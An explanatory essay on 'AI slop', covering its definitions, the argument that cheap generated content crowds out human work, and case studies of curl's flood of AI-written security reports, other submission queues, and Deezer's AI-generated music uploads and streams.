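# AI slop: whether cheap generated content drowns out attention

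## What "slop" means and the argument that it floods attention

"Slop" commonly means low-quality content that people mass-produce with generative AI. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), which announced "slop" as the dictionary's choice, lists examples including absurd videos, off-kilter advertising images, fake news, junky AI-written books and office reports that waste a colleague's time. LinkedIn has recently added a button for reporting slop, according to Furze's *What is AI slop?* (2026).

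People complain about both the quality and the quantity of slop. The more serious complaint is about quantity, that cheap machine-made material is filling feeds, search results and inboxes to the point where people no longer see what other people make. That claim can be tested with data, but counting slop requires a definition, and the word has been used loosely.

### From pig feed to word of the year

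Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) traces the word "slop" from dung or slime in the 14th century to liquid waste and later rubbish television. Merriam-Webster starts later, with soft mud in the 1700s and food waste, as in pig slop, in the 1800s. These dates are rough. Language Log's *Ask LLOG*, a 2026 discussion on a linguistics blog, turned up the food-waste sense in a 1747 essay that protests on behalf of pigs against the "nauseous Slop" they got from brewers and distillers. A book reviewer applied the word to bad reading matter in 1897, and a comic verse in a farming magazine did the same in 1920.

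The internet slang is newer and may come from "goyslop", an antisemitic joke about cheap processed food that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, coined in 2016. The journalist Max Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, thinks the slang probably began there, then lost its reference to Jews and became a general word for low-effort content that barely entertains. Contributors to Language Log doubted that 4chan was the source, since comparing bad entertainment to pig feed is so obvious that many writers could have done it independently. Either way, people made the slop of the 2010s. Online writers still use "fantasyslop" for interchangeable fantasy novels, and Read calls look-alike SUVs "carslop".

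References to AI slop go back at least to 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. The word researcher Garson O'Toole (2024) reported on the American Dialect Society's mailing list that he had found "AI-generated slop" in *Rolling Stone* on 27 January 2024. The term spread through a complaint about Google, which had begun to place AI-written answers above some of its search results. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) reproduces the post, in which an X user called the answers useless "LLM slop" that took up half the screen (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that writes text). On 6 May 2024 a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" wrote that slop was becoming the word for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had for unwanted email.

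Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, took up the remark two days later. He told the *Guardian* that before the word "spam" was in use, not everyone saw that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. He hoped "slop" would make people see publishing unchecked AI output the same way. By June *The New York Times* was explaining the term in an article that The Star (2024) reprinted, which included Willison's example, "Ignore that article; it's slop".

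Australia's Macquarie Dictionary picked "AI slop" as its word of the year in November 2025, and *The Economist* and Merriam-Webster both picked "slop" late that year. The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" on 9 January 2026, with more than three hundred people taking part. It had considered "AI slop" a year earlier. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that by 2025 the word could stand alone because people often understood that it referred to AI.

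### Three definitions

*Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) defines slop as AI output that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Its example is an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights not to miss. Willison later shortened the definition to "unrequested and unreviewed". He uses language models himself, and he argues that plenty of what they write is not slop, just as plenty of promotional material is not spam.

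Merriam-Webster defines slop by its content, as "digital content of low quality" that people usually make in quantity with AI, whether or not anyone asked for it. MINT Lab's *AI Slop*, a review of the literature, finds the same split between practice and product in nearly every attempt at a definition. It also fairly objects that "low quality" needs a standard, which the dictionary doesn't provide.

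In a post that Willison shared in March 2026, a Bluesky user called Neurotica defined slop as anything that takes people more effort to consume than it took to make. Neurotica wrote it after a colleague kept sending them raw output from Gemini, Google's chatbot. This definition depends only on the asymmetry of effort, the gap between the small effort of making an item and the larger effort of reading or checking it. It does not mention AI, so a careless form letter written by a person could qualify.

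The three tests give different answers about ordinary content. One example is a ten-second AI video of a talking cat that somebody made in a few minutes, one of hundreds from an account the viewer follows for such videos. Another is an accurate, readable chatbot answer that a colleague pastes into an email without reading it.

| Definition | Source | Talking-cat video the viewer follows | Accurate answer pasted unread |
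|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested and unreviewed AI content | Willison | Not slop: the viewer asked for it | Slop |
| Low-quality AI content, usually made in quantity | Merriam-Webster | Slop, if the quality is low | Not slop: the quality is fine |
| More effort to consume than to produce | Neurotica | Not slop: it takes seconds to watch | Slop: seconds to paste, minutes to read |

The effort test has become popular, and it seems closest to what annoys people. Furze, who writes about AI in education, ran three polls on LinkedIn in 2026 that drew about 450 votes. Asked why slop is bad, 54% chose low effort, while the options about inaccuracy and deception drew 22% combined. Only 8% of 188 respondents called slop an unavoidable by-product of the technology, and just over half blamed the author. The voters were mostly educators who already followed the subject, so the polls are weak evidence about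 the public at large.

Commenters objected to Furze's effort test because a person can work for days on something worthless or write something valuable in a minute, and because readers can only guess how much work went into a text. Furze therefore rewrote the definition to depend on how much effort a reader *believes* the author made. The new version is more accurate but less comfortable, because the work of a careful writer who used AI for a first draft can now be called slop just like output that someone pasted unread.

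Academics dispute whether slop can be strictly defined and whether it is plainly bad, as Kommers, Duede, Gordon and colleagues (2026) do in *Why Slop Matters*. Slop is also hard to count, because no survey of millions of web pages can establish who asked for each page or how long its author worked on it. Researchers can estimate how many items a machine generated, but that total includes good AI work along with slop.

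### The steps of the flood argument

The claim that slop drowns out attention is a chain of five steps:

1. The cost of making an article, a picture, a song or a message falls close to zero.
2. People therefore publish far more of them, including items that would never have repaid a person's labour.
3. The hours that people can spend reading, watching and listening stay about the same.
4. The means of choosing among items (search rankings, editors, a person's own skimming, and recommender systems, the software that chooses what a platform shows each user) fail to hold back the extra material.
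5. Human work takes up a smaller part of what people see, and its makers lose audience or income, or give up.

Few people would dispute that content has become cheaper to produce. Béchard writes in *Scientific American* that slop costs its makers almost nothing, while everyone else is left with doubt and demands on their attention. Supply rises wherever publishing brings a reward, such as advertising money or the payments that platforms make to people who post. The idea that attention is limited comes from a much older source.

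In a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an "information-rich world", the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist (2015) reprints the passage, in which Simon also argues that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He urged friends to include their reading time when working out what a newspaper cost them, and the total alarmed them, though they kept their subscriptions.

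The imbalance Simon observed between senders' and readers' time existed before slop. A newspaper's readers, taken together, have always spent more hours on an article than the reporter did, because there are so many of them, and nobody considered that an abuse. With generative AI, the imbalance can appear with a single reader, who spends ten minutes on a message that took the sender ten seconds. Senders are no longer held back by having to put at least as much effort into writing a message as the recipient puts into reading it.

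But Simon concluded that somebody had to allocate attention well, not that people would drown in information. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells one of his examples, about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials, up to the foreign minister, could read the extra output. Simon's rule was that a new information system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An AI that writes reports for others to read fails this test, while one that sorts a thousand messages down to five passes. His work therefore supports the premise that attention is scarce, but leaves open whether efforts to select what deserves it will fail.

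### Flooding as a way to silence people

Censorship researchers had meanwhile found governments that deliberately made selection fail. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), the doctoral dissertation of the political scientist Margaret Roberts, sets out three methods of controlling information online. Fear means that people know they may be punished for what they say or share. Friction makes information harder to reach, for instance by slowing a website or moving a search result down the page. Flooding adds so much other material that the unwelcome information gets lost.

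Roberts told The Monkey Cage (2018) that flooding works because internet users are mostly impatient, so a slight change in how easy something is to find has a large effect on what they read. In a later interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, she described flooding as a tax on information. Anyone determined enough can still get the information, but most people are not that determined.

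Tim Wu, an American legal scholar, applied the idea to constitutional law in 2017, when he asked whether the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, had become obsolete. Courts had built its modern doctrine on the assumption that speakers were few and listeners had time for them. Wu argued that speech is now abundant and attention scarce, so a censor does better to target listeners. He cited an estimate by Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, most of which praise the country and change the subject rather than argue with critics. Wu also gave an American example that is closer to present worries about inboxes. In 2017 a US regulator invited public comments on its plan to drop net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and somebody used bots to file fake comments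 under more than a hundred thousand stolen identities.

Slop differs from government flooding in its intent, since a government that floods has a target and most people who make slop only want clicks. That difference may not matter much to the person whose post disappears. Talgatova (2026), a review of research on how states control information, describes flooding as control that overwhelms and distracts, and that silences indirectly if people stop trusting information and turn away. Slop could do that too, even though no one coordinates it.

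Roberts's findings also limit the comparison. She told Chen that the tax on information stops working in a crisis or when censors interfere with entertainment, because people then take the trouble to look. When China blocked Instagram, many people downloaded software to get around it. If the same holds for slop, a flood does little harm to a singer people search for by name and much more to an unknown one they would have found by chance. Roberts also said it was very difficult to measure how censorship affects opinion or action. The evidence that flooding changes what people read is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they think.

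### Three shares

Much of the confusion about slop comes from mixing up three measures. The *supply share* is the fraction of newly published items that are AI-generated. The *exposure share* is the fraction of items shown to people in a feed, search page or playlist that are AI-generated. The *attention share* is the fraction of people's reading, watching or listening that goes to AI-generated items.

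Suppose a video platform receives 1,000 new clips in a day, and 600 of them are AI-generated. The supply share is 60%. The recommender system ranks most of the AI clips low, so they make up only 20 of every 100 clips that appear on users' screens, an exposure share of 20%. Users scroll past many of those and spend 8% of their viewing time on them, which is the attention share. A headline reporting the 60% would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about what people watched.

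AI's share of attention can also exceed its share of supply. If AI made only five of the thousand clips and two of them went viral, its supply share would be half a percent, but its attention share might be large. New uploads also compete with everything published before them, and a listener can spend a whole evening on records from the 1970s. The three shares would be equal only if the platform picked new items at random and people spent the same time on each, so any difference between them reflects selection by software or by people.

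An inbox whose owner has to open everything has almost no selection. The supply share there equals the exposure share, and triage, the first reading that decides whether an item deserves further work, takes up the owner's time. This setting best fits the comparison with a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker makes a computer service unusable by sending it more requests than it can handle.

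Crowding out means that human work loses audience, income or producers because AI-generated work takes its place. A high share of attention going to AI-generated work would not prove this, because that attention may have come from other machine-made filler or from idle time. To show crowding out, a researcher has to look at what happened to human work and its producers.

### What a filter does as supply grows

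Because so much depends on selection, it matters how a good filter performs as the number of AI items grows. If a feed receives 100 human items and 100 AI items, and its filter removes 90% of the AI items and, by mistake, 2% of the human ones, 98 human items and 10 AI items remain. The feed is then about 91% human. That share falls if the number of AI items grows while the filter and the number of human items stay the same.

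| AI items posted | AI items left | Human items left | Human share of the feed | Items to look through to find ten human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 98 | 91% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 49% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 9% | 112 |

The filter still catches nine in ten AI items, but more get through because there are many more of them. To keep the feed 91% human against 1,000 AI items, it would have to catch 99% of them, cutting its miss rate from 10% to 1%. Each further tenfold increase in AI items would require another tenfold cut in the miss rate to keep the human share the same.

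Stricter filter settings can also hide human work. If catching 99% of the AI items meant also removing 20% of the human ones, 80 human items and 10 AI items would remain. The feed would look nearly as clean as before, at 89% human, but the filter would have removed a fifth of the people who posted. Where AI items are rare, say 10 among 1,000 human ones, even the original filter removes 9 AI items and 20 human ones, so most of what it removes is human.

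The calculation treats everything that passes the filter as equally visible, but a recommender system shows each user only a small selection. It can push weak items down without data on who made them, or push them up if people click. The calculation also holds the catch rate constant, although people who post for money will try different versions until one gets through.

Many filters rely on an AI detector, software that estimates whether a text, image or track was machine-generated. Developers usually build one by training a program to tell apart large numbers of samples known to be made by humans or machines. Some text detectors instead use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because models tend to pick likely words more consistently than people do. Detectors for music and images look for faint regularities that the generating software leaves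 in the signal. All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more machine-made work but also wrongly flags more work made by people.

Detectors miss AI text when it is very short, when someone has reworded it, or when it comes from a model newer than the detector's training samples. False positives, in which a detector or moderator wrongly treats human work as AI-generated, tend to involve plain and predictable prose, including prose by people writing in a second language. Mixed work, such as a human draft polished by a chatbot, has no clearly correct label.

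These errors affect the published shares. A detector that catches 90% of AI items and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would report a share of 2% in a collection with no AI items, and 46% in a collection that was half AI. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. In the second case, subtracting 2 from 46 and dividing by 88, the difference between the two rates, gives the true share of 50%. But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which are measured on test samples that may not resemble what people actually post. The corrected share also counts all AI-generated items, including the food bank guide and the careful, well-edited article.

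## The curl project: security reports that people must read

The flood argument should work best for an inbox whose owner has to open everything, and the best-documented one belongs to curl. curl is free software that moves data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, and its developers estimate that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, has blogged regularly about its security reports. His numbers have an obvious weakness, because the people who sorted good reports from bad were worn out by the bad ones. But in 2025 the project also published the reports, including the bad ones, so outsiders could check the sorting.

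### How a denial-of-service attack works

Each request to a web server takes up some of its limited memory, processor time and connections until the server has answered it. A denial-of-service attack sends requests faster than the server can finish them. A queue builds up and fills, and ordinary visitors wait until their browsers time out. The attacker hasn't broken into the server, which still works normally but uses its capacity on the attacker's requests.

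The attack works when a request takes little effort to send and a lot of work to answer. Some attackers send so much junk that it clogs the connection. Others send a modest number of well-formed requests that each set off heavy work, such as a search through a whole database. Those are harder to stop because a real visitor might have sent them. Attackers also send from thousands of machines (a "distributed" attack, or DDoS), so blocking any one of them achieves little.

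Defenders typically block misbehaving addresses, limit how much one sender can ask for, or demand a small proof of effort before doing anything that takes much work. They run quick checks before slower ones. They also buy more capacity and, as a last resort, drop the traffic they cannot handle.

Commentators have borrowed the term for slop in general. *The Flood*, by Neural Horizons, likens slop to a distributed attack on human attention that fills feeds and search results with noise. The comparison fits curl's inbox better than it fits feeds or search results, because a security team cannot skip a report.

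| Part of the attack | On a web server | In curl's security inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resource | Memory, processor time, connections | The working hours of seven people |
| Request | A page or a search | A report of a suspected security flaw |
| Cost of sending | A fraction of a second | A prompt to a chatbot |
| Cost of answering | Much more than the cost of sending | Three or four people, for 30 minutes to three hours each |
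| Many sources | Thousands of hijacked machines | New accounts, which anyone can open |
| Who loses out | Ordinary visitors | People with real flaws to report, and the rest of curl's work |

### Reports per week, hours per report

A team can keep up with its queue only if the number of reports per week, multiplied by the hours each report takes, stays below the hours its members have. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) gives all three figures for curl. The project received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours apiece. Stenberg works on curl full time, so he still has time for other things after wasting three hours on a report. He guessed that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project.

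Stenberg's six colleagues have 18 hours a week between them. If he and three of them look at every report, the reports use up those hours as follows.

| Reports per week | Colleagues' hours at 30 minutes each | At one hour each | At three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 72 |

The team can handle two reports a week, but if both are hard, Stenberg's colleagues do nothing else. Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote the post. If each report takes an hour from each of three people, eight reports take 24 hours. The team has only 18 hours available, so two reports are left unfinished. If eight keep arriving each week, the backlog grows by two every week.

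Halving the time spent on each report saves as much time as halving the number of reports. Bad reports that maintainers can recognize in a minute therefore take little of their time, even when many arrive. curl had dealt with plenty of these for years.

### The bounty and its decline

In April 2019 curl began paying people who found security flaws, through HackerOne, a company that runs these "bug bounties" for software makers. An outside fund later took over the payments. By the time the bounty closed, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026).

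Most of the reports have always been wrong. In late 2024 Stenberg published a tally of the first 477. The team had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, about 15%, and another 92 as ordinary bugs. One was still under review, and the other 311 described no bug. Some senders had run a scanner over the code or the website and pasted in its output. Stenberg still called the bounty an undisputed success, because the team could usually dismiss a bad report within a few minutes. He worried more about long, well-argued reports that were false. Too many of those could "cause a denial of service in the project", he wrote, because security comes first and the team would have to stop its other work.

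Generative AI then made plausible false reports as easy to write as obvious ones. In May 2025 a HackerOne user reported a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The user attached demonstration code, a description of the test set-up and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts how Stenberg told the story at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The function the user blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was also invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

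By early July 2025, the curl team had recognised about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine. Stenberg also saw more of what he called human slop, which took just as long to read. He often suspected that it had passed through a chatbot but could not prove it. The confirmed rate stayed below 5% for the whole year, down from more than 15% in earlier years. At 15%, the team reads six or seven reports for every real vulnerability, and at 5% it reads twenty. If four people each spend an hour on every report, the work needed to find one real vulnerability rises from about 27 hours to 80.

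AI may not account for the entire fall. Stenberg wondered whether earlier bounty hunters had already found the easy flaws, and he complained that reporters had become keener to exaggerate trivial findings than to help fix them. AI also helped curl when people used it carefully. In October 2025 the developers finished working through 809 possible problems listed by two AI-based analysis tools, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 17 October that about 15% had proved real. That rate is no better than the bounty's in its good years, but the developers had agreed to look at the list, knew where it came from and could work through it at their own pace.

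### What the team tried

The curl team defended itself against false reports much as a server operator defends against an attack. It required people to declare on the submission form whether they had used AI, but Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The team banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, which does little to deter users with no reputation to lose. Stenberg publicly mocked the worst submissions, which helped somewhat, though many senders sincerely believed they were doing curl a favour.

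People kept suggesting that curl charge reporters a deposit and refund it to the honest ones. This is the nearest equivalent to demanding proof of effort, and it would probably have slowed down the people sending slop. Stenberg rejected the idea because handling payments from all over the world takes work, and because a deposit would also deter some people with real flaws to report.

Curl has escaped the problem in pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose, though other projects complain of slop there. Some 200 automatic jobs build and test each pull request, and nobody needs to look at it until the results are good. No such test exists for a security report, because a person has to work out whether its argument is right.

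The reward money was still an incentive to send bad reports. A critical flaw could earn $10,000 in theory, and a minor one about $500. Even with a 1% chance of the smallest reward, a report that took a couple of minutes to generate was worth about $5 on average. According to It's FOSS (2026), seven reports arrived within 16 hours in one week of January 2026, and some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability. The project ended the bounty on 31 January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems.

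### Other projects

HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous four quarters, curl's report volume had risen steeply, while theirs had stayed about flat or fallen slightly. This counts against the view that easily generated text floods every inbox, since people could have used the same chatbots to send reports to Ruby. It also counts against Stenberg's suspicion that the money explained much of the problem, because the other projects paid too. He left the question open. People may point chatbots at curl first because it is famous and written in C, a language notorious for memory errors, but that is a guess.

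Security reports later increased at other projects. In March 2026, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some were now getting hundreds at a time, and each report could take a maintainer two to eight hours. At two hours each, a hundred reports would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Robinson partly blamed autonomous agents, which look for flaws and file reports without a person who could answer questions afterwards.

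Companies saw the same rise, and curl seems to have been an early case rather than an exception. Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks of March and that most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. HackerOne's submissions grew by 76% in the year to March, according to AI Directory's *ai generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*.

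The best figures for open source more widely come from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. According to the summary in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), respondents estimated that about one in four code changes in their queues was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there worried more about burnout than about bad code. About a third of projects formally allow AI-assisted work, and one in ten bans it.

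The one-in-four figure is hard to use because it combines bad human code with AI code of any quality and is based on impressions. About a quarter of the maintainers have no check on AI-assisted code. Six in ten contributors said they review AI-written code line by line before sending it. Maintainers and contributors may both be right if a few careless people send a large share of the changes.

### Better reports and a heavier load

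Over the next couple of months, the fabricated reports to curl nearly stopped. On 4 February 2026, days after the bounty closed, Stenberg thought that closing it might make little difference. In his weekly email of 12 February, he noted that reports had become less frequent, though some slop still arrived. By the time he wrote *curl security moves again* (2026), the slop had largely stopped. He could not tell whether this was because curl no longer paid rewards or because it had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's system lacked basic features, such as a way to label slop or publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

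From then on, reports came faster than ever and most of them were good. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that one arrived every 20 hours. Four days later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to between 15% and 16%, at or above its level before the slop, and that an unusually high share of the rest were real bugs. Nearly all the reporters used AI. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg answered that it had changed nothing and that "the tooling changed".

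He has some support for that. When he asked on Mastodon whether others saw the same pattern, people from more than two dozen projects confirmed it, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, and closing curl's bounty is very unlikely to have improved their reports. But Bugcrowd's customers, who still paid for flaws, were getting mostly junk in the month that curl's reports improved. Better tools and the end of the bounty may both have helped curl.

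The improvement increased the team's workload. In *The pressure*, written a few weeks after the April figures, Stenberg put the volume at four to five times that of 2024 and twice that of 2025. One report every 20 hours is about eight a week, a rate that was exceptional in July 2025 but ordinary in 2026. The time per report also rose. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for a talk in October, he gave the time as "hours to days per issue" and noted that better reports take longer to process. If the average report took one person eight hours, eight a week would take 64 hours.

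Good reports take longer to handle than false ones. Once the team rejects a false report, it only has to close it. Once it confirms a real one, somebody has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, work out which version introduced it, draft a public warning and discuss all of this with the reporter. In 2025, when 5% of reports were confirmed and the volume was half what it is now, curl had to do this about once every five weeks, but with 15% confirmed at the present volume, it has to do it more than once a week. Stenberg, who was already working 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

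Finding flaws has become very cheap. Stenberg's slides quote the firm Contrast Security on an AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Paying engineers just to read them, at half an hour each, would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan.

### A month off, then minor flaws in public

In June Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July, except from customers with support contracts. A few other projects joined in, including the image-processing program ImageMagick (Stenberg's weekly email, 20 June 2026). His account of the month, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), is cheerful. One person emailed him a report anyway and he ignored it. No emergency came up, although he conceded that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause. The maintainers went back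 to the features, reviews and documentation that the reports had pushed aside.

The clearest evidence of crowding out in curl's story is that the neglected work resumed within days of the reports stopping. Reopening did not bring a surge of delayed reports either. At the spring rate, thirty or more would have arrived in July, but only seven came in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. His email of 14 August still described the rate as low. That week, curl also banned a researcher who had submitted a slop report of the older kind after an AI badly misled him.

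The relief was over by autumn. On 14 October curl shipped a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including its first serious one since October 2023. *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains that this flaw could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of somebody uploading a file to it, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely in practice. An employee of the AI company Anthropic had found the flaw with a new scanning service.

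A week later Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage. From 26 October the project would ask people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue page, so that outsiders could help assess reports, check fixes and write warnings. Only reports of serious flaws would stay private. Stenberg acknowledged that each report would need as much work as before, and that attackers would have a little longer to exploit the minor flaws.

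The team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws but decided against it because rejected reporters can appeal. Another body may then give the flaw a number in CVE, the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, anyway. Instead, curl raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Models had begun to try strange combinations of curl's many options until something odd happened, and Stenberg saw no sense in warning the public about sequences that no real program would use.

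Curl itself invited the next test of the policy. In late October it enrolled in Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November it received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all minor, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining claim was the reverse of the truth, since the suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove.

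Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed at something real, a remarkably high share by the standards of 2025. Stenberg still wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if later batches were as trivial, because no user had ever run into the problems. If three part-time colleagues each spent an hour on every report, the 45 reports would take 135 hours, more than seven weeks of their combined time on the 2025 estimate. The team reached a first verdict on all of them within two weeks, by working hard and perhaps by spending less time on each. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

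curl's troubles in 2025 and 2026 therefore had different causes. In 2025 volume hurt because most reports were wrong and took a long time to disprove. In 2026 most were right, and volume hurt because somebody had to act on them, including the many that hardly mattered. A filter that removed every AI-written report would have fixed the first problem and been a disaster in the second. In October Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months and that AI had played a part in every one. He declined to call them slop, since they were mostly accurate, if far too long. Under the definition that turns on asymmetry of effort, many of them would still qualify.

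### Where the attack comparison breaks down

The people sending reports to curl wanted a reward, credit or a safer internet. None were trying to shut the project down, and many would have been sorry to hear that they were doing harm. People who mean well may follow instructions, as nearly everyone did in July when curl asked them to wait. Bans and ridicule are less useful, because they work on malice and few of the senders were malicious. An attack on a server stops when the attacker gets bored, is paid or is caught, but no one person's decision can end the flood of reports, because hundreds of people who have never met produce it.

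A server operator can also discard traffic in bulk once most of it is clearly worthless. curl's team can't safely do this, because a report it skips may be the one about the malicious server. Stenberg also cites obligations to the companies that buy support from curl and pay for secure releases, and to everyone else whose devices contain the software. The July pause shows that these obligations are more flexible than he had thought, but it was short and everyone knew when it would end. Closing the inbox permanently would leave the flaws for anyone else who was looking for them.

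A more hopeful difference is that a flaw is gone once it has been reported and fixed, whereas an attacker can send the same request forever. Stenberg suggests that the wave may level off after a few years, as it did with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random input until it breaks. But every new feature brings new flaws, and there are practically endless far-fetched combinations to test. How long the load lasts will depend a good deal on whether projects like curl can refuse to treat trivial findings as vulnerabilities.

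### Other queues that people must read

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and accepts unsolicited work, stopped taking submissions on 20 February 2023. By then, its editor, Neil Clarke, had received around 700 human-written stories and about 500 machine-written ones that month. He said that the machine-written stories were bad and easy to recognise, and that most of their senders came from outside the field, drawn by online advice about easy money. The magazine reopened in March. Clarke faced a dilemma that curl would face later, because a fee or a rule favouring known authors would have reduced submissions but also shut out new writers and many from poorer countries. Mistaken rejections did less harm at the magazine, though, because they lost it only a good story, whereas dismissing a valid curl report could leave people's phones vulnerable.

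arXiv, the free archive where researchers post papers before formal review, has a similar queue that volunteer moderators must check. At the end of October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. The moderators said they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated reading lists. The new rule leaves the first reading of these papers to journals and conferences.

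Conference reviewers have themselves turned to AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in machine learning, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from some 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, examined the roughly 76,000 reviews and estimated that 21% were fully AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the papers. If the detector is anywhere near right, AI wrote a much larger share of the reviews than of the papers.

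## Deezer: half of new music uploads, a small share of listening

curl's security team has to read every report, but nobody has to listen to every new song. A flood of machine-made music could fill a streaming service's servers and still reach few people. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, is a good place to check, because it has run an AI detector on incoming tracks since January 2025 and publishes both the number it finds and the share of plays they get. It counts only "fully AI-generated" tracks, so a singer who records a song and uses AI to mix it should not be in the total.

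### Ninety thousand tracks a day

The number of AI tracks delivered to Deezer each day rose from about 10,000 in January 2025 to about 90,000 in June 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) cover the early part of the series, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* has the figures for April 2026. The other rows come from Deezer's press releases. The last column is calculated from the number of AI tracks and their share of deliveries. For example, if 10,000 AI tracks are 10% of deliveries, the other 90% is 90,000 tracks.

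| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all new tracks | Other new tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

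The Next Web reported that AI music made up more than half of June's uploads. But the notes to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) tie the figure to peak days, so the average for the month may have been just under half.

The last column matters more for the flood argument than the headline does. So far, AI tracks have added to other uploads, growing ninefold in a year and a half while the rest stayed at roughly 90,000 tracks a day. The figures are rounded, which may explain the September dip, and some of the "other" tracks contain AI work that doesn't meet Deezer's definition. But if musicians were giving up in large numbers, the column should be falling, and it isn't.

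### How much of it people play

In November 2025, Deezer (2025) said AI music made up about 0.5% of streams and estimated that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had set up software to play the tracks. By January, Deezer (2026) said AI music made up to 3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams had been fraudulent in 2025, "depending on the month". Since then the company has repeated 1–3% for the share of streams and the same 85% for fraud.

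If AI music gets 1–3% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

| AI music's share of all streams | Genuine share if 70% is fraud | Genuine share if 85% is fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (November 2025) | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 1% (2026, low end) | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| 3% (2026, high end) | 0.90% | 0.45% |

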